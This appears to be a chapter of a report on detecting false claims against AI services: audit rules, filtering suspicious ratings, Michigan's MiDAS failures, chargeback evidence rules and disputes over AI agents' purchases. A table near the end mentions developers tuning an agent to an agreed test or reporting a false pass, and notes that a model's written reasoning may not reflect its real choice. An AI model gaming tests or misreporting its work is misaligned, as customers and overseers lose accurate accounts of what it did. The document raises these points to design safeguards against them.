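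$$P(\text{false} \mid i) = \frac{z\,p_i^f}{z\,p_i^f + (1-z)\,p_i^n}$$

This probability rises with the ratio, so the ranking puts the claims most likely to be false at the top.

Suppose that 10% of refund claims are false at the AI service that refunds $100 for a failed job and spends $20 on each check. The service watches for two signs. The first is that the customer opens the delivered file again after reporting that it was useless, which happens with 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones. The second is that the customer complains in the last few days before their bill is due, which happens with 30% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the signs occur independently within each group of claims, the service can multiply these figures to get the frequency of each combination of signs.

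| Pattern | Share of false claims | Share of true claims | Ratio | Chance that the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 42% | 85.5% | 0.49 | 5% |
| Complained just before the bill | 18% | 9.5% | 1.9 | 17% |
| Reopened the file | 28% | 4.5% | 6.2 | 41% |
| Both signs | 12% | 0.5% | 24 | 73% |

A $20 check of a $100 claim pays for itself if the claim has at least a 20% chance of being false. A service that cares only about the money it recovers would therefore check every customer who reopened the file and nobody else. Dionne and colleagues prove that the cheapest rule always has this form, even if the insurer's audit budget is limited. The insurer audits every claim with a suspicion score above some cut-off and none below it, though it may audit only some of the claims exactly at the cut-off.

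A fixed rule like this still works as a random audit if claimants can't predict which signs it uses. In the example, a liar who doesn't know the signs has a 40% chance of being checked, while an honest customer has a 5% chance.

### A car insurer's claims

Dionne and colleagues applied the method to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. They compared 673 files in which investigators had established or suspected fraud with 1,129 files that seemed free of fraud. Thirteen signs helped tell the two groups apart. The strongest were alerts from experts and outside organizations, and falsified or duplicated documents. Others included a vague description of the accident, pressure for a quick settlement and a delay in filing.

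The average claim cost the insurer €1,284, and an audit cost €280. The researchers assumed that 8% of claims were false and calculated what the insurer would spend under each possible cut-off, counting both the audits and the false claims it failed to catch.

| Rule | Files audited | False claims audited | Honest claims audited | Hit rate | Yearly cost per policyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
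| Audit every claim | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | €61.60 |
| Audit from the 10th pattern up | 48% | 94% | 44% | 16% | €30.75 |
| Audit from the 194th pattern up | 9.23% | 67% | 4% | 57.8% | €13.21 |
| Audit nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | €22.60 |

The *hit rate* is the share of audited claims that turn out to be false. The best cut-off is at the 194th of the 8,192 patterns, where a claim has about a 22% chance of being false and a €280 audit of a €1,284 claim breaks even. Auditing every claim would cost far more than auditing none.

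The insurer received about 500,000 claims in the period, and without audits it would have paid €51 million on false ones. Under the best rule, it would spend about €13 million on audits and still pay €17 million on the false claims it missed, for a net saving of about €21 million.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The 8% is an estimate, and if the true share were 4%, the same cut-off would give a hit rate of only about 40%. Dionne and colleagues also assume that an audit always reveals the truth and that the signs occur independently. They count suspected fraud as fraud, so some of the 673 claimants may have been honest. In the main calculation, they assume that audits deter nobody. If audits do deter people, the insurer should audit more and would save more.

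### Audits that lose money and bonuses that misdirect them

In the refund example, checking a customer who complained just before their bill was due costs $20 and saves $17 on average, so these checks lose money. But if liars also risk losing a $100 account, as before, the service has to check at least half of false claims to deter them. Checking only customers who reopened the file covers 40% of false claims. Also checking everyone who complained just before their bill was due raises this to 58%, which is enough to deter lying.

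Under the narrower rule, 100 of 1,000 claims are false. The service makes 85 checks for $1,700 and pays 60 false claims, which brings its total cost to $7,700. Under the wider rule, if everyone responds to the odds of being checked, only the 900 honest claims remain. The service checks about 131 of them for about $2,600 and finds no false claims. To deter the same lies with purely random checks, it would have to check 450 honest customers for $9,000.

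Dionne and colleagues show that the best rule can, in general, include audits that lose money, so they advise insurers not to run a fraud unit as a profit center.

Paying investigators a fixed bonus for each false claim they catch also leads them to favor the files most likely to contain one. Suppose that 70% of suspicious claims from throwaway accounts are false, compared with 20% of those from businesses on long contracts. With a $50 bonus, an investigator earns an average of $35 per file from throwaway accounts and $10 per file from businesses, and so will neglect the businesses. Yet checking the businesses may deter more false claims, because businesses have contracts to lose.

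How much to audit each group depends on how many false claims it files and how strongly it responds to audits, so the best policy usually produces different hit rates in different groups. Investigators who pursue the cases most likely to yield a catch will tend to equalize those rates. Dionne and colleagues propose a larger bonus where catches are rarer. In the example, a bonus of $175 for catching a business would make the two kinds of file equally attractive to investigators. An AI developer should likewise be wary of judging a trust-and-safety team by the number of accounts it closes.

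### When liars learn the signs

A sign loses value as liars learn to avoid it. Suppose a sign appears in a share $\alpha^f$ of false claims and $\alpha^n$ of true ones, and a fraction $s$ of liars can switch it off. If all liars are equally able to do this, Dionne and colleagues find that the sign remains useful as long as

$$(1-s)\,\alpha^f > \alpha^n$$

Customers reopen the file in 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones, so reopening stays useful as a warning sign until 87.5% of liars can avoid it, for example by saving a copy before they complain. A complaint made just before the bill is no longer a useful sign once two-thirds of liars pick another date. If 80% of them do, the sign appears in 6% of false claims and 10% of true ones, and a service that still treated it as suspicious would be checking the customers who are more likely to be honest.

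Signs of misreporting in the text of a report are probably the easiest to avoid. A hundred ratings with the same wording used to be good evidence of a campaign, but anyone can now have a language model word each one differently. A year of ordinary paid use is harder to fake. Because people can avoid the signs they know about, a developer has a reason to keep its signs secret, although secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to defend themselves. Dionne and colleagues leave how liars and insurers adapt to each other over time for later work.

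### Scores that repeat old suspicions

An insurer mostly investigates claims that its staff already suspect, so a score built from those files will tend to reproduce the staff's suspicions and exaggerate the risk. Suppose 1,000 customers file claims late, and the staff audit the 100 who sound evasive on the phone and find 40 false claims. If the database records lateness but not tone of voice, the score will rate late claims as 40% likely to be false. If 45 of the other 900 claims are also false, the true rate is 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%.

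The European data have this kind of weakness because all 673 files counted as false came from claims that handlers had already referred to the fraud unit. The researchers also drew about 1,000 files at random from claims the insurer had not suspected, found some indication of fraud in 55 of them, and left those 55 out. The calculation that the best rule would catch 67% of false claims therefore applies mainly to the kinds of fraud that handlers already recognized.

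Pinquet, Ayuso and Guillen (2007), in *Selection Bias and Auditing Policies for Insurance Claims*, correct for the bias statistically. They estimate one equation for whether the staff audit a claim and another for whether the claim is false, and allow for unrecorded factors that affect both. This removes the expected overestimate and gives results close to those from random audits, but the results vary somewhat with which variables go into the equations.

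A model can also go wrong if the insurer keeps updating it with audits that the model itself selected. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulate an insurer that always audits the claim with the highest score. Two features, each measured from 0 to 1, raise the chance of fraud, and each has a true weight of 1. The audited claim always has both features at their maximum, so the insurer learns how risky that combination is but not how much each feature contributes. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would fit the results just as well. After 1,000 audits, the estimated weights had settled on wrong values.

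Revelas and colleagues propose choosing which claims to investigate at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and the model gives one claim a 40% chance of being false, another 20% and the remaining eight 5% each. These figures add up to 100%, so they are also the chances of selection. In the simulations, the insurer learned the correct weights with this method. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that it always works, and testing it on real claims would require a set that an insurer had chosen at random and investigated.

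They also tried Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing the use of what an auditor already knows against learning more. It quickly identified the riskiest claims but remained poor at estimating fraud among the least risky, because it rarely selected those claims. This would matter to an auditor that wanted to check whether the customers it trusted were honest.

The safest course is to choose some audits at random. For the refund service, a random check costs $20 and saves $10 on average, so 100 a month would lose $1,000. In return, the service would learn about lies that its signs don't cover and honest customers it wrongly suspects. A developer that filters ratings should likewise check a random share of both the ratings it keeps and those it discards, because it won't discover the filter's mistakes if it only deletes the ratings with the highest suspicion scores.

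### Michigan's unemployment system

Under the best rule for the European insurer, about four in ten of the people it investigates are honest, or roughly 19,500 people in 500,000 claims. An investigation that clears them takes some of their time and may annoy them, but if the insurer treated a high score as proof, it would accuse all of them of fraud.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency similarly used a computer system called MiDAS to look for signs that people had claimed benefits dishonestly. In many cases, the agency also used it to make fraud findings and impose penalties without human review. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, the penalty was 400% of the benefits at issue, on top of repayment and interest, so someone who had received $10,000 would owe at least $50,000.

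Many of the false accusations came from a crude test of whether people had worked while claiming benefits. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency averaged them over all 13 weeks. A person who earned $6,000 in the first six weeks and then lost the job would appear to have earned about $460 every week, including the weeks spent unemployed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of one batch of reversals to this averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

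The state eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

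The 93% error rate that many accounts give comes from an earlier, smaller review of the computer-only cases, which Associated Press (2017) reported. Neither figure means that the agency was wrong about the money in all those cases. In most of the reversals in the final review, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but the system had classed their honest mistakes as fraud.

One claimant, Grant Bauserman, received a bill for $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund before concluding that he had been eligible all along. Another, Teddy Broe, missed the deadline because the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer used. Both got their money back. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally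 Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes more lasting harm to other people, including seized wages, foreclosures and bankruptcies.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer in August 2015, and by August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. After the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages, the state agreed to pay a further $20 million. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a court approved the settlement in January 2024 for about 3,200 people. Many others could not take part because an earlier ruling had limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

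The agency also stood to gain financially from its accusations. Kohl writes that its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS started. This gave the state little financial reason to look for false findings, though it doesn't prove that anyone wanted them.

### Minority views that look like fraud

Developers have no equivalent of quarterly wage records to check ratings against, so they may look for false ratings by looking for unusual ones. An account that keeps disagreeing with everyone else could belong to someone trying to steer the model. It could also belong to a patient with a rare disease who knows the standard answer is wrong for people like them, or to someone whose religion or dialect few other raters share.

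Suppose 10,000 people rate a model. A campaign controls 100 of them, 500 sincerely hold a minority view, and the other 9,400 mostly agree with one another. A score based on disagreement flags 80 of the campaigners, 300 of the sincere minority and 94 of the rest. The developer has caught 80% of the campaign, but only 17% of the flagged raters belong to it. If the developer discards all the flagged raters, the minority's share of those remaining falls from 5% to 2%, and the model will fit their views less well.

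An investigation can establish some facts about raters, such as whether 80 accounts share a payment card or were all created within an hour, but it can't establish what a rater truly prefers. Such evidence is a better basis for suspicion than the opinion itself, though it also has innocent explanations. People in one clinic or congregation may share a network and may well have encouraged one another to send feedback.

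Reports of a new fault can look suspicious for similar reasons. After a bad update, many people may complain within hours, in similar words, about something nobody had complained about before. A filter trained on past campaigns could easily mistake these complaints for another campaign.

### The developer's interest in disbelief

Developers have an interest in doubting some reports. A true report that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice may lead to a refund, a lawsuit or a delayed release. The developer also chooses which signs count as suspicious and where to set the cut-off. Several of the European insurer's signs, such as a confused account of what happened or insistent demands for a quick response, would also fit someone who had been badly hurt.

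Write $a$ for the harm the developer prevents by discarding a false report, and $b$ for the harm it causes by discarding a true one. If the report has a probability $P$ of being false, discarding it does more good than harm when

$$P > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose that training on a false report of harm would cost $300, and that ignoring a true one would cost $2,700, nearly all of which would fall on users. The developer should discard a report only if it is at least 90% likely to be false. But if the developer bears just $100 of the $2,700 and considers only its own losses, its cut-off drops to 25%. It would discard a report that is 40% likely to be false, even though that report is 60% likely to be true.

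This can happen without anyone at the company being dishonest. Staff may adjust the filter until the complaints look manageable, and readily believe the result because it suits them. A developer can reduce the risk by sending every report of serious harm to a safety team, whatever its score, and by letting someone outside the product team examine a random sample of dismissed reports. But the outside reviewer would need access to private conversations, and the safety team would have to read many baseless reports.

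### Review, appeal and reduced weight

The most obvious safeguard is to have a person examine each flagged report before the company acts on it. Kohl told Michigan Public (2020) that staff review had dramatically reduced wrongful accusations in Michigan. But the state also reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator, so human review is not enough if the reviewer relies on the same faulty evidence. Reviewers who know a report has a high score may also look for reasons to confirm the suspicion. A developer could hide the scores from them and mix in some low-scoring reports.

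Review takes money and time. Reading the 474 flagged ratings in the example would cost $2,370 at $5 each, and the example has only 10,000 raters. During the pandemic, Michigan's agency opened far more investigations than it could finish. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that about 800,000 were still open in December 2022, and that the agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of them. An honest claimant stuck in that backlog was hardly better off than one the agency had wrongly accused. Despite its caution, the agency paid billions to fraudsters in the same period, according to Bridge Michigan.

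Appeals let people supply facts that the auditor doesn't have, but many people never appeal. In Michigan, appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about one in 14. The state's auditor general found that only 8% of the computer's fraud findings that people appealed were upheld, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. Kohl points out that people had 30 days to appeal, even if the notice went to an old address and they never saw it.

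Users whose ratings a developer discards are in an even weaker position, because normally nobody tells them. The developer could notify them and invite an explanation, but a detailed notice would show liars which signs to avoid. For a thumbs-down, the developer could reasonably say that it had discounted the rating without listing the signs. But someone who stands to lose a refund or an account should see the evidence, even if that makes a few signs less useful.

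For ratings, the developer can also reduce the weight of a suspicious report instead of discarding it or banning the user. In the example with 10,000 raters, the choice has these effects:

| What the developer does with flagged ratings | Sincere minority's share of the total weight | Campaign's share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them in full | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Counts them at half weight | 3.6% | 0.6% |
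| Discards them | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Giving suspicious reports half weight preserves more of the minority's influence, but also more of the campaign's. Users keep their accounts and can go on reporting, so a mistaken suspicion does less damage and is easier to reverse. But if the same people receive half weight in every round of training, their views will consistently have too little influence on the model, and these people are unlikely to notice. Reduced weight is also the wrong response to a report that a model recommended a lethal dose of a drug. Even if the report is probably false, someone should check what the model wrote.

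## Chargebacks: what evidence settles a disputed purchase

Customers who want their money back from an AI service can ask the company or their bank, but only the company has records of what they did. Escalent's *Chargebacks* (2026), a study sponsored by Mastercard, found that cardholders go straight to the bank in 75% of disputes. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, according to FStech's *Visa rolls out suite of AI-powered dispute resolution tools*. To settle disputes cheaply, card networks have written detailed rules about which evidence wins, and the strictest rule relies on records that existed long before the dispute.

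### The path of a dispute

Suppose a subscriber pays an AI service $100 online, uses the service, and then tells the bank that somebody else must have made the payment. The subscriber's bank, which issued the card, is the *issuer*. The AI service is the merchant, and the bank that processes its card payments is the *acquirer*. The issuer credits the subscriber and reclaims the $100 from the acquirer through a *chargeback*. The acquirer then takes the money from the merchant.

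The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence to the issuer through the acquirer. Visa calls this stage pre-arbitration in fraud disputes. If the issuer rejects the evidence, the acquirer can ask Visa to arbitrate, and the losing side also pays a fee.

| Stage | Who is short of the $100 |
|---|---|
| The subscriber pays | The subscriber |
| The issuer credits the subscriber | The issuer, for a short time |
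| The issuer charges the payment back | The merchant, or the acquirer if the merchant can't pay |
| The merchant's evidence succeeds | The issuer, unless it bills the subscriber again |
| Visa arbitrates | Whichever side loses |

The merchant bears the loss at the third stage because the purchase took place online. *When Customers Become Fraudsters* (Mattei and van Wezel, 2025) explains that card networks make merchants liable for fraud when the card isn't present and issuers liable when it is. An online merchant can usually shift the liability to the issuer by having it authenticate the buyer at checkout, for example with a code sent to a phone.

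### Why banks rarely question their customers

In the earlier example of a service that couldn't commit to audits, a $20 check of a $100 claim was worthwhile once a fifth of claims were false. The service bore the whole loss. If an auditor bears only a share $\lambda$ of the loss, it needs a false share of at least

$$\mu = \frac{c}{\lambda t}$$

before checking pays, where $c$ is the cost of a check and $t$ the amount claimed. An issuer that would bear 10% of the loss would save at most $10 by exposing a false $100 claim, so it wouldn't spend $20 on a check even if every claim were false. In an ordinary online fraud dispute, the issuer expects to bear nothing.

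Issuers also gain from believing their customers. In Escalent's survey of 100 executives at US card issuers, 67% had seen customers use their cards more after winning a fraud dispute, and 24% had seen them use their cards less after losing one. Cardholders win about nine disputes in ten. A fifth of issuers don't count how many transactions each customer disputes, and two-thirds of those said they didn't want to inconvenience customers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that US law requires card issuers to carry out a reasonable investigation, but a bank can meet that duty without investigating very thoroughly.

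Merchants have a reason to check claims, but often can't afford to. They told Escalent that each chargeback costs them an average of $46 in outside fees and $82 in internal work. That $128 total is more than the subscriber's $100, although the merchant would incur some of it even without contesting the claim. A merchant with too many disputes can also face penalties from the card networks or lose its ability to take cards. Visa sells a service called Resolve that automatically refunds some disputes before they become chargebacks. A false claim can therefore succeed even if neither the bank nor the merchant believes it.

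### Compelling Evidence 3.0

Until 2023, a merchant could answer a fraud claim by showing that the buyer's IP address, email address, physical address and telephone number all matched an earlier purchase, but the issuer could still continue the dispute. Visa changed this with Compelling Evidence 3.0, a rule that applies to disputes processed from April 15, 2023.

According to Visa's *Dispute Rule Updates* (2022), the merchant must show that it provided the goods or services, and that the same card paid for two earlier purchases that the issuer never reported as fraud. All three purchases must also share at least two of these identifiers: the customer's login, the delivery address, the internet (IP) address, and the device, which merchants recognize by an ID or by a "fingerprint" of its settings and software. At least one of the matching identifiers must be the IP address or the device. If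 the evidence meets these conditions, liability moves to the issuer, which "will not be allowed to continue the dispute".

According to Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2023), the two earlier purchases must be between 120 and 365 days old when Visa processes the dispute. For a dispute processed on December 1, 2026, they must have been made between December 1, 2025 and August 3, 2026. The upper limit keeps the history reasonably recent. The lower limit stops a dishonest cardholder from destroying the evidence by disputing the earlier purchases as well. Visa's *Evolution of Compelling Evidence* (2022) explains that purchases more than 120 days old are past the deadline for a fraud dispute.

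An earlier purchase still counts if the cardholder disputed it for a reason other than fraud. This makes sense because someone who complains that a product was faulty is admitting they bought it.

The rule does not help with new customers. A monthly subscriber needs about five months to have two payments that are old enough, and a customer who pays once a year won't have two within the period. The people most likely to cheat can therefore keep opening new accounts, as they can to escape an audit penalty. Visa has since widened the rule. Chargeflow, a company that contests chargebacks for merchants, writes that from October 24, 2026 the earlier purchases can come from other merchants. Visa (2026) writes that it has also checked for qualifying purchases automatically in the United States since October 2025.

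A match also identifies only a device or a connection, so it can't show who made the purchase. If a teenager buys something on a parent's laptop, the parent may honestly report an unknown charge and lose the dispute. The rule applies only to claims that the cardholder didn't make the purchase. If a subscriber claims instead that the AI service never worked, two old payments from the same laptop aren't evidence against that claim.

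The transfer of liability changes what banks do, though less than one might expect. Eleven banks told Mattei and van Wezel that when a merchant's evidence meets Visa's conditions, they charge the cardholder in 64% of cases and refund the cardholder at their own expense in the other 36%. Banks presumably give these refunds to keep customers whose business is worth more to them than the disputed amount.

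### How common is first-party misuse?

Estimates of first-party misuse range from about 20% of fraudulent disputes to about 44% of all chargebacks. Much of the difference comes from what people count and what they divide by.

The lower figure is from Visa, which adds that the share reaches 30% for online merchants with many sales. Mattei and van Wezel, of the research firm Datos Insights, got figures from 18 banks, which classed 14% of all their chargebacks as misuse, 57% as fraud by outsiders and 30% as unrelated to fraud. Misuse is therefore 14 of every 71 chargebacks that involve fraud, or about 20%, which matches Visa's figure if Visa counts only disputes in which the cardholder claims fraud.

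The 840 merchants in the same research put misuse at 21% of all chargebacks. Mattei and van Wezel think the merchants are closer to the truth, because merchants can see which device placed an order and where they sent it. But merchants lose the money, so they may be quicker to suspect a customer. Getting 44% from the banks' figures requires adding every dispute unrelated to fraud to the 14%, including true complaints about faulty goods.

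Definitions matter as much, because Mattei and van Wezel count only cardholders who know that they authorized the purchase, while Visa also counts people who don't recognize a merchant's name on their statement and people whose relatives made the purchase. In the Datos survey, more than 2,200 consumers said whether they had ever disputed a transaction knowing that they or a family member had made it. Their answers give an idea of how many people the wider definition adds.

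| Answer | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, because I couldn't pay or didn't want to | 11% | 9% | 16% |
| Yes, but I was mistaken | 12% | 8% | 15% |

Counting the people who said they were mistaken roughly doubles the total. Some of them may have lied, and so may some of those who answered no.

Many of these figures come from companies with something to sell. Visa offers merchants several tools against misuse, and since April 2026 it has charged a fee for some successful uses of Compelling Evidence 3.0. Mastercard paid for the Javelin study that Escalent published. These companies have a reason to prefer a broad definition, though that doesn't make their figures wrong.

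The estimates also rest on what banks, merchants and consumers told Datos and Javelin they had seen or done. Neither firm investigated a random sample of disputes, as Medicare's reviewers do with medical claims. The surveys therefore support the conclusion that misuse is common, but no one has measured its true rate.

### Purchases made by AI agents

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the customer may not see the order until it arrives. An agent can buy the right jacket in the wrong color, or misread a budget. The customer authorized the agent but not that purchase, and the usual evidence does little to settle the dispute. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), the device and IP address on the order often belong to the company that runs the agent. Two orders from the same server may come from different people.

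US law treats disputed debit and credit card purchases differently. According to Goodwin, a law firm, a debit payment counts as authorized if the consumer gave the AI agent the means to pay, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. With a credit card, the consumer can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. Goodwin expects some people who only regret a purchase to claim one of these grounds. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, is less certain about debit cards in *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, because regulators haven't said how the rules apply to AI agents.

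The three large American card networks have taken different approaches. Visa's rulebook of October 24, 2026 makes cardholders responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, according to Chargeflow, which cites rule 4.1.23.10. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes the wording as "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The provider must verify the cardholder's identity, stay within the criteria the cardholder set, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days.

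This gives cardholders a reason to choose a reliable agent and write careful instructions, but also a reason to disguise what went wrong. Visa hasn't created a dispute category for an agent's mistake, so someone whose agent booked the wrong hotel may be more likely to get a refund by claiming that the hotel was not as described, or that they never authorized an agent. The hotel could then lose the money for the agent's error. The agent's provider bears no chargeback loss under the network's rules, so its reasons to prevent mistakes are its contracts, its reputation and the risk that Visa will disqualify it.

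In March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which links the customer's identity, the customer's instructions and the agent's action in a tamper-resistant record, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). If a customer asked for a blue jacket under $200, the record would contradict a later claim that they had asked for a green one, and it would support their dispute if the agent bought a red one.

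Such a record can't settle a dispute over something the instructions left out. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The passenger could reasonably say that the ticket had to be usable. Customers may also learn that vague instructions make it easier to complain later. Mastercard's public rules don't mention AI agents, as FBT Gibbons observed in 2026, so it is unclear how much weight the record would carry in a dispute.

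On April 14, 2026, American Express promised to cover AI agents' mistakes itself. Its *The next generation of commerce* sets out preliminary terms. For a claim to qualify, the agent must be registered and must have sent American Express the instructions that the customer authenticated. The purchase must differ from those instructions, and the customer must first try to return it. American Express may refuse a claim if it is fraudulent or if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel.

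A promise to pay for mistakes tempts customers to blame the agent for purchases they regret. Unlike an ordinary card issuer, the company that decides these claims also pays them, so it has a reason to check them. The check is also easy, because it compares an order with a written instruction. Refusing claims over subjective instructions, such as to book the "best" hotel, keeps the check easy but leaves customers without cover where agents need the most judgment. A customer could still get an option to cancel by writing an instruction that an agent will probably get wrong, such as a demand for an obscure fabric. Having to return the goods makes this less attractive.

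A payment can also bypass the card networks. FBT Gibbons describes x402, a system that lets an agent pay immediately in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. Because x402 has no chargebacks, nobody can win one with a false claim, but a customer whose agent bought the wrong thing also has no standard way to get the money back.

False disputes over agents' purchases have been predicted but not yet measured. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* relays warnings from a chargeback company and from the Consumer Bankers Association, which is concerned that agents' mistakes could overwhelm the dispute system. Neither these warnings nor the law firms' analyses include a count of false claims. There was also little to count in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) described adoption as relatively limited and Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect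 Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026) noted that cardholders still approved each payment. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on November 13, 2026, also asks the user to approve every purchase, with a face scan or similar check. As long as such approval remains normal, customers will find it hard to deny having agreed to an order, but disputes will be harder to settle when agents buy without asking.

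### When claimants can fake the evidence

Merchants and networks keep device records, but many claims depend on evidence from the claimant, such as a photograph of a broken vase. Costly state falsification, the second approach to insurance fraud that Picard describes, suits these claims. It assumes that the insurer can't find out the truth, however much it spends, and can only choose a payment rule that makes faking less rewarding.

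Lacker and Weinberg (1989) worked out how two people should share a risk when one of them can disguise the outcome at a cost. In the simplest case, disguising each dollar costs the same amount, say 30 cents. People then stay honest as long as claiming an extra dollar of loss brings them no more than 30 cents. A contract that prevents faking therefore leaves them bearing at least 70% of any additional loss.

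Crocker and Morgan (1998) applied the idea to insurance, where faking tends to become harder the further a claim departs from the truth. A simplified version shows why the best contract pays less than the full claimed loss at the margin. Suppose that inflating a claim by $x$ dollars costs the claimant $kx^2/2$, and that the insurer pays an extra $s$ dollars for each extra dollar claimed. The claimant inflates until another dollar would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at

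$$x = \frac{s}{k}$$

With $k$ = 0.01 and full payment at the margin ($s$ = 1), everyone inflates their claims by $100 and spends $50 to do it. The insurer can foresee this and reduce all payments to match, so nobody gains on average and the $50 is wasted. If $s$ is 0.8, people inflate their claims by $80 and waste $32.

The disadvantage of a lower $s$ is that people bear part of their true losses. Suppose this is as bad for them as losing $R(1-s)^2/2$ dollars for certain, where $R$ reflects how large their risk is and how much they dislike it. When $s$ is 1 they bear no risk, so a slight reduction in $s$ costs them almost nothing, while the waste begins to fall at once. The best $s$ is therefore always below 1. Minimizing the two costs together gives

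$$s = \frac{Rk}{1+Rk}$$

With $R$ = $400, the best rule changes as faking gets cheaper:

| Cost of inflating a claim by $100 | Paid per extra dollar claimed | Inflation per claim | Cost of faking and of risk together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 80 cents | $80 | $40 |
| $12.50 | 50 cents | $200 | $100 |
| $5 | 29 cents | $286 | $143 |

If cheaper image tools cut the cost of faking to a quarter of what it was, the best contract pays only 50 cents per extra dollar, and people still inflate their claims more than before. As the cost of faking approaches zero, the best contract approaches paying everyone the same amount, regardless of their claims or evidence.

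Crocker and Morgan find that the best contract overpays small losses and underpays large ones. If the average loss is $1,000 and $s$ is 0.8, a policyholder who inflates as expected gets $600 for a true loss of $500 and $1,800 for a true loss of $2,000. A company that copies this rule gives people a reason to invent small losses. It also pays an honest policyholder $64 less than someone with the same loss who adds the usual $80, because the rule already allows for the lie.

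Reports from 2025 suggest that AI has made some of this evidence easier to fake. In December, Wired described a buyer who told a Chinese seller of live crabs that most had arrived dead, and sent pictures and videos as proof. The seller noticed that the number of male and female crabs changed from one video to the next, and the police detained the buyer for eight days. In the same article, the fraud-prevention company Forter estimated that the use of AI-altered images in refund claims had grown by more than 15% since the start of the year. In October, the Financial Times reported that AppZen, which sells software for checking employees' expenses, had found that AI-made receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted that September, up from none a year earlier.

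Insurers noticed edited images earlier. Allianz's British business reported that cases involving manipulated photographs, videos and documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, though much of that was simple editing of real pictures.

These figures show that people submit such images and that companies catch more of them than they used to, but not how common the images are. A 15% rise could start from a very low level, better detection alone raises the count, and the count misses the most convincing fakes. Forter and AppZen also have a commercial interest in the figures because they sell the detection.

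A merchant can respond by asking for something that is still hard to fake, such as the broken vase itself. American Express's rule that customers must first try to return an agent's purchase has the same effect. Customers of an AI service usually have nothing to send back, and they can easily fake a screenshot of a chatbot's bad answer, so the service needs evidence that does not come from them.

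### Records the customer cannot alter

AI services keep much better records than a shop that sells vases. They can log each instruction, reply and action an agent takes on computers that the customer can't access. If they save the inputs and the model version, they can also rerun the job. They can agree with the customer in advance on a test, such as checking whether two copies of a database match, and store the result.

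| Record | What it can help settle | How the customer could still mislead | How the developer could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the agent's actions | What the agent did, and when | Give it bad files, or cut off its access | Edit or withhold entries |
| Replay of the job | Whether the failure recurs | Hide a change made outside the saved inputs | Use a better model or different settings |
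| Result of an agreed test | Whether the work met a stated condition | Insist on a test that good work can fail | Tune the agent to the test, or report a false pass |

The log of the original job is usually the strongest evidence. A language model's output is often partly random, so replaying the job can give a different result. If an agent succeeds in 19 of 20 replays, the customer's complaint about the original run may still be true. Replays are more useful for supporting a complaint than for refuting one, because the complaint is very believable if the agent fails every time.

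Even a complete log of an agent's actions doesn't show why it chose one hotel over another. TinyFish makes this criticism of Visa's order confirmations, which record what the agent bought but not how it interpreted the request. The developer could also store the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced the choice.

The larger weakness is that the developer controls all these records and keeps the customer's $100 if the records show a success. Card issuers have a similar worry about merchants. Some issuers told Mattei and van Wezel that nobody checks the quality of the data merchants submit under Compelling Evidence 3.0, although Visa said in 2022 that it runs algorithms to look for anomalies. Mattei and van Wezel suggest that banks compare the merchant's data with their own records of the device and IP address the customer uses for mobile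 banking, which the merchant can't alter.

A developer can limit its own ability to rewrite a log by computing a digital fingerprint of it when a job ends and sending the fingerprint to the customer and an outside party. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the log. In a dispute, the arbitrator computes the fingerprint again and compares the two. A match doesn't prove that the log was complete or true to begin with. But a developer that wanted to falsify it would have to do so before knowing which customers would complain, and so would have to falsify many logs to win a few disputes. Visa's 120-day rule limits cardholders in a similar way, because they can't deny old purchases once they have a reason to.

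The best evidence comes from a party with no stake in the result. If an agent moves a database between two hosting companies, each host keeps its own log of the transfer, and neither the customer nor the developer can edit those logs.

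## Paying for an AI agent's results on the customer's word

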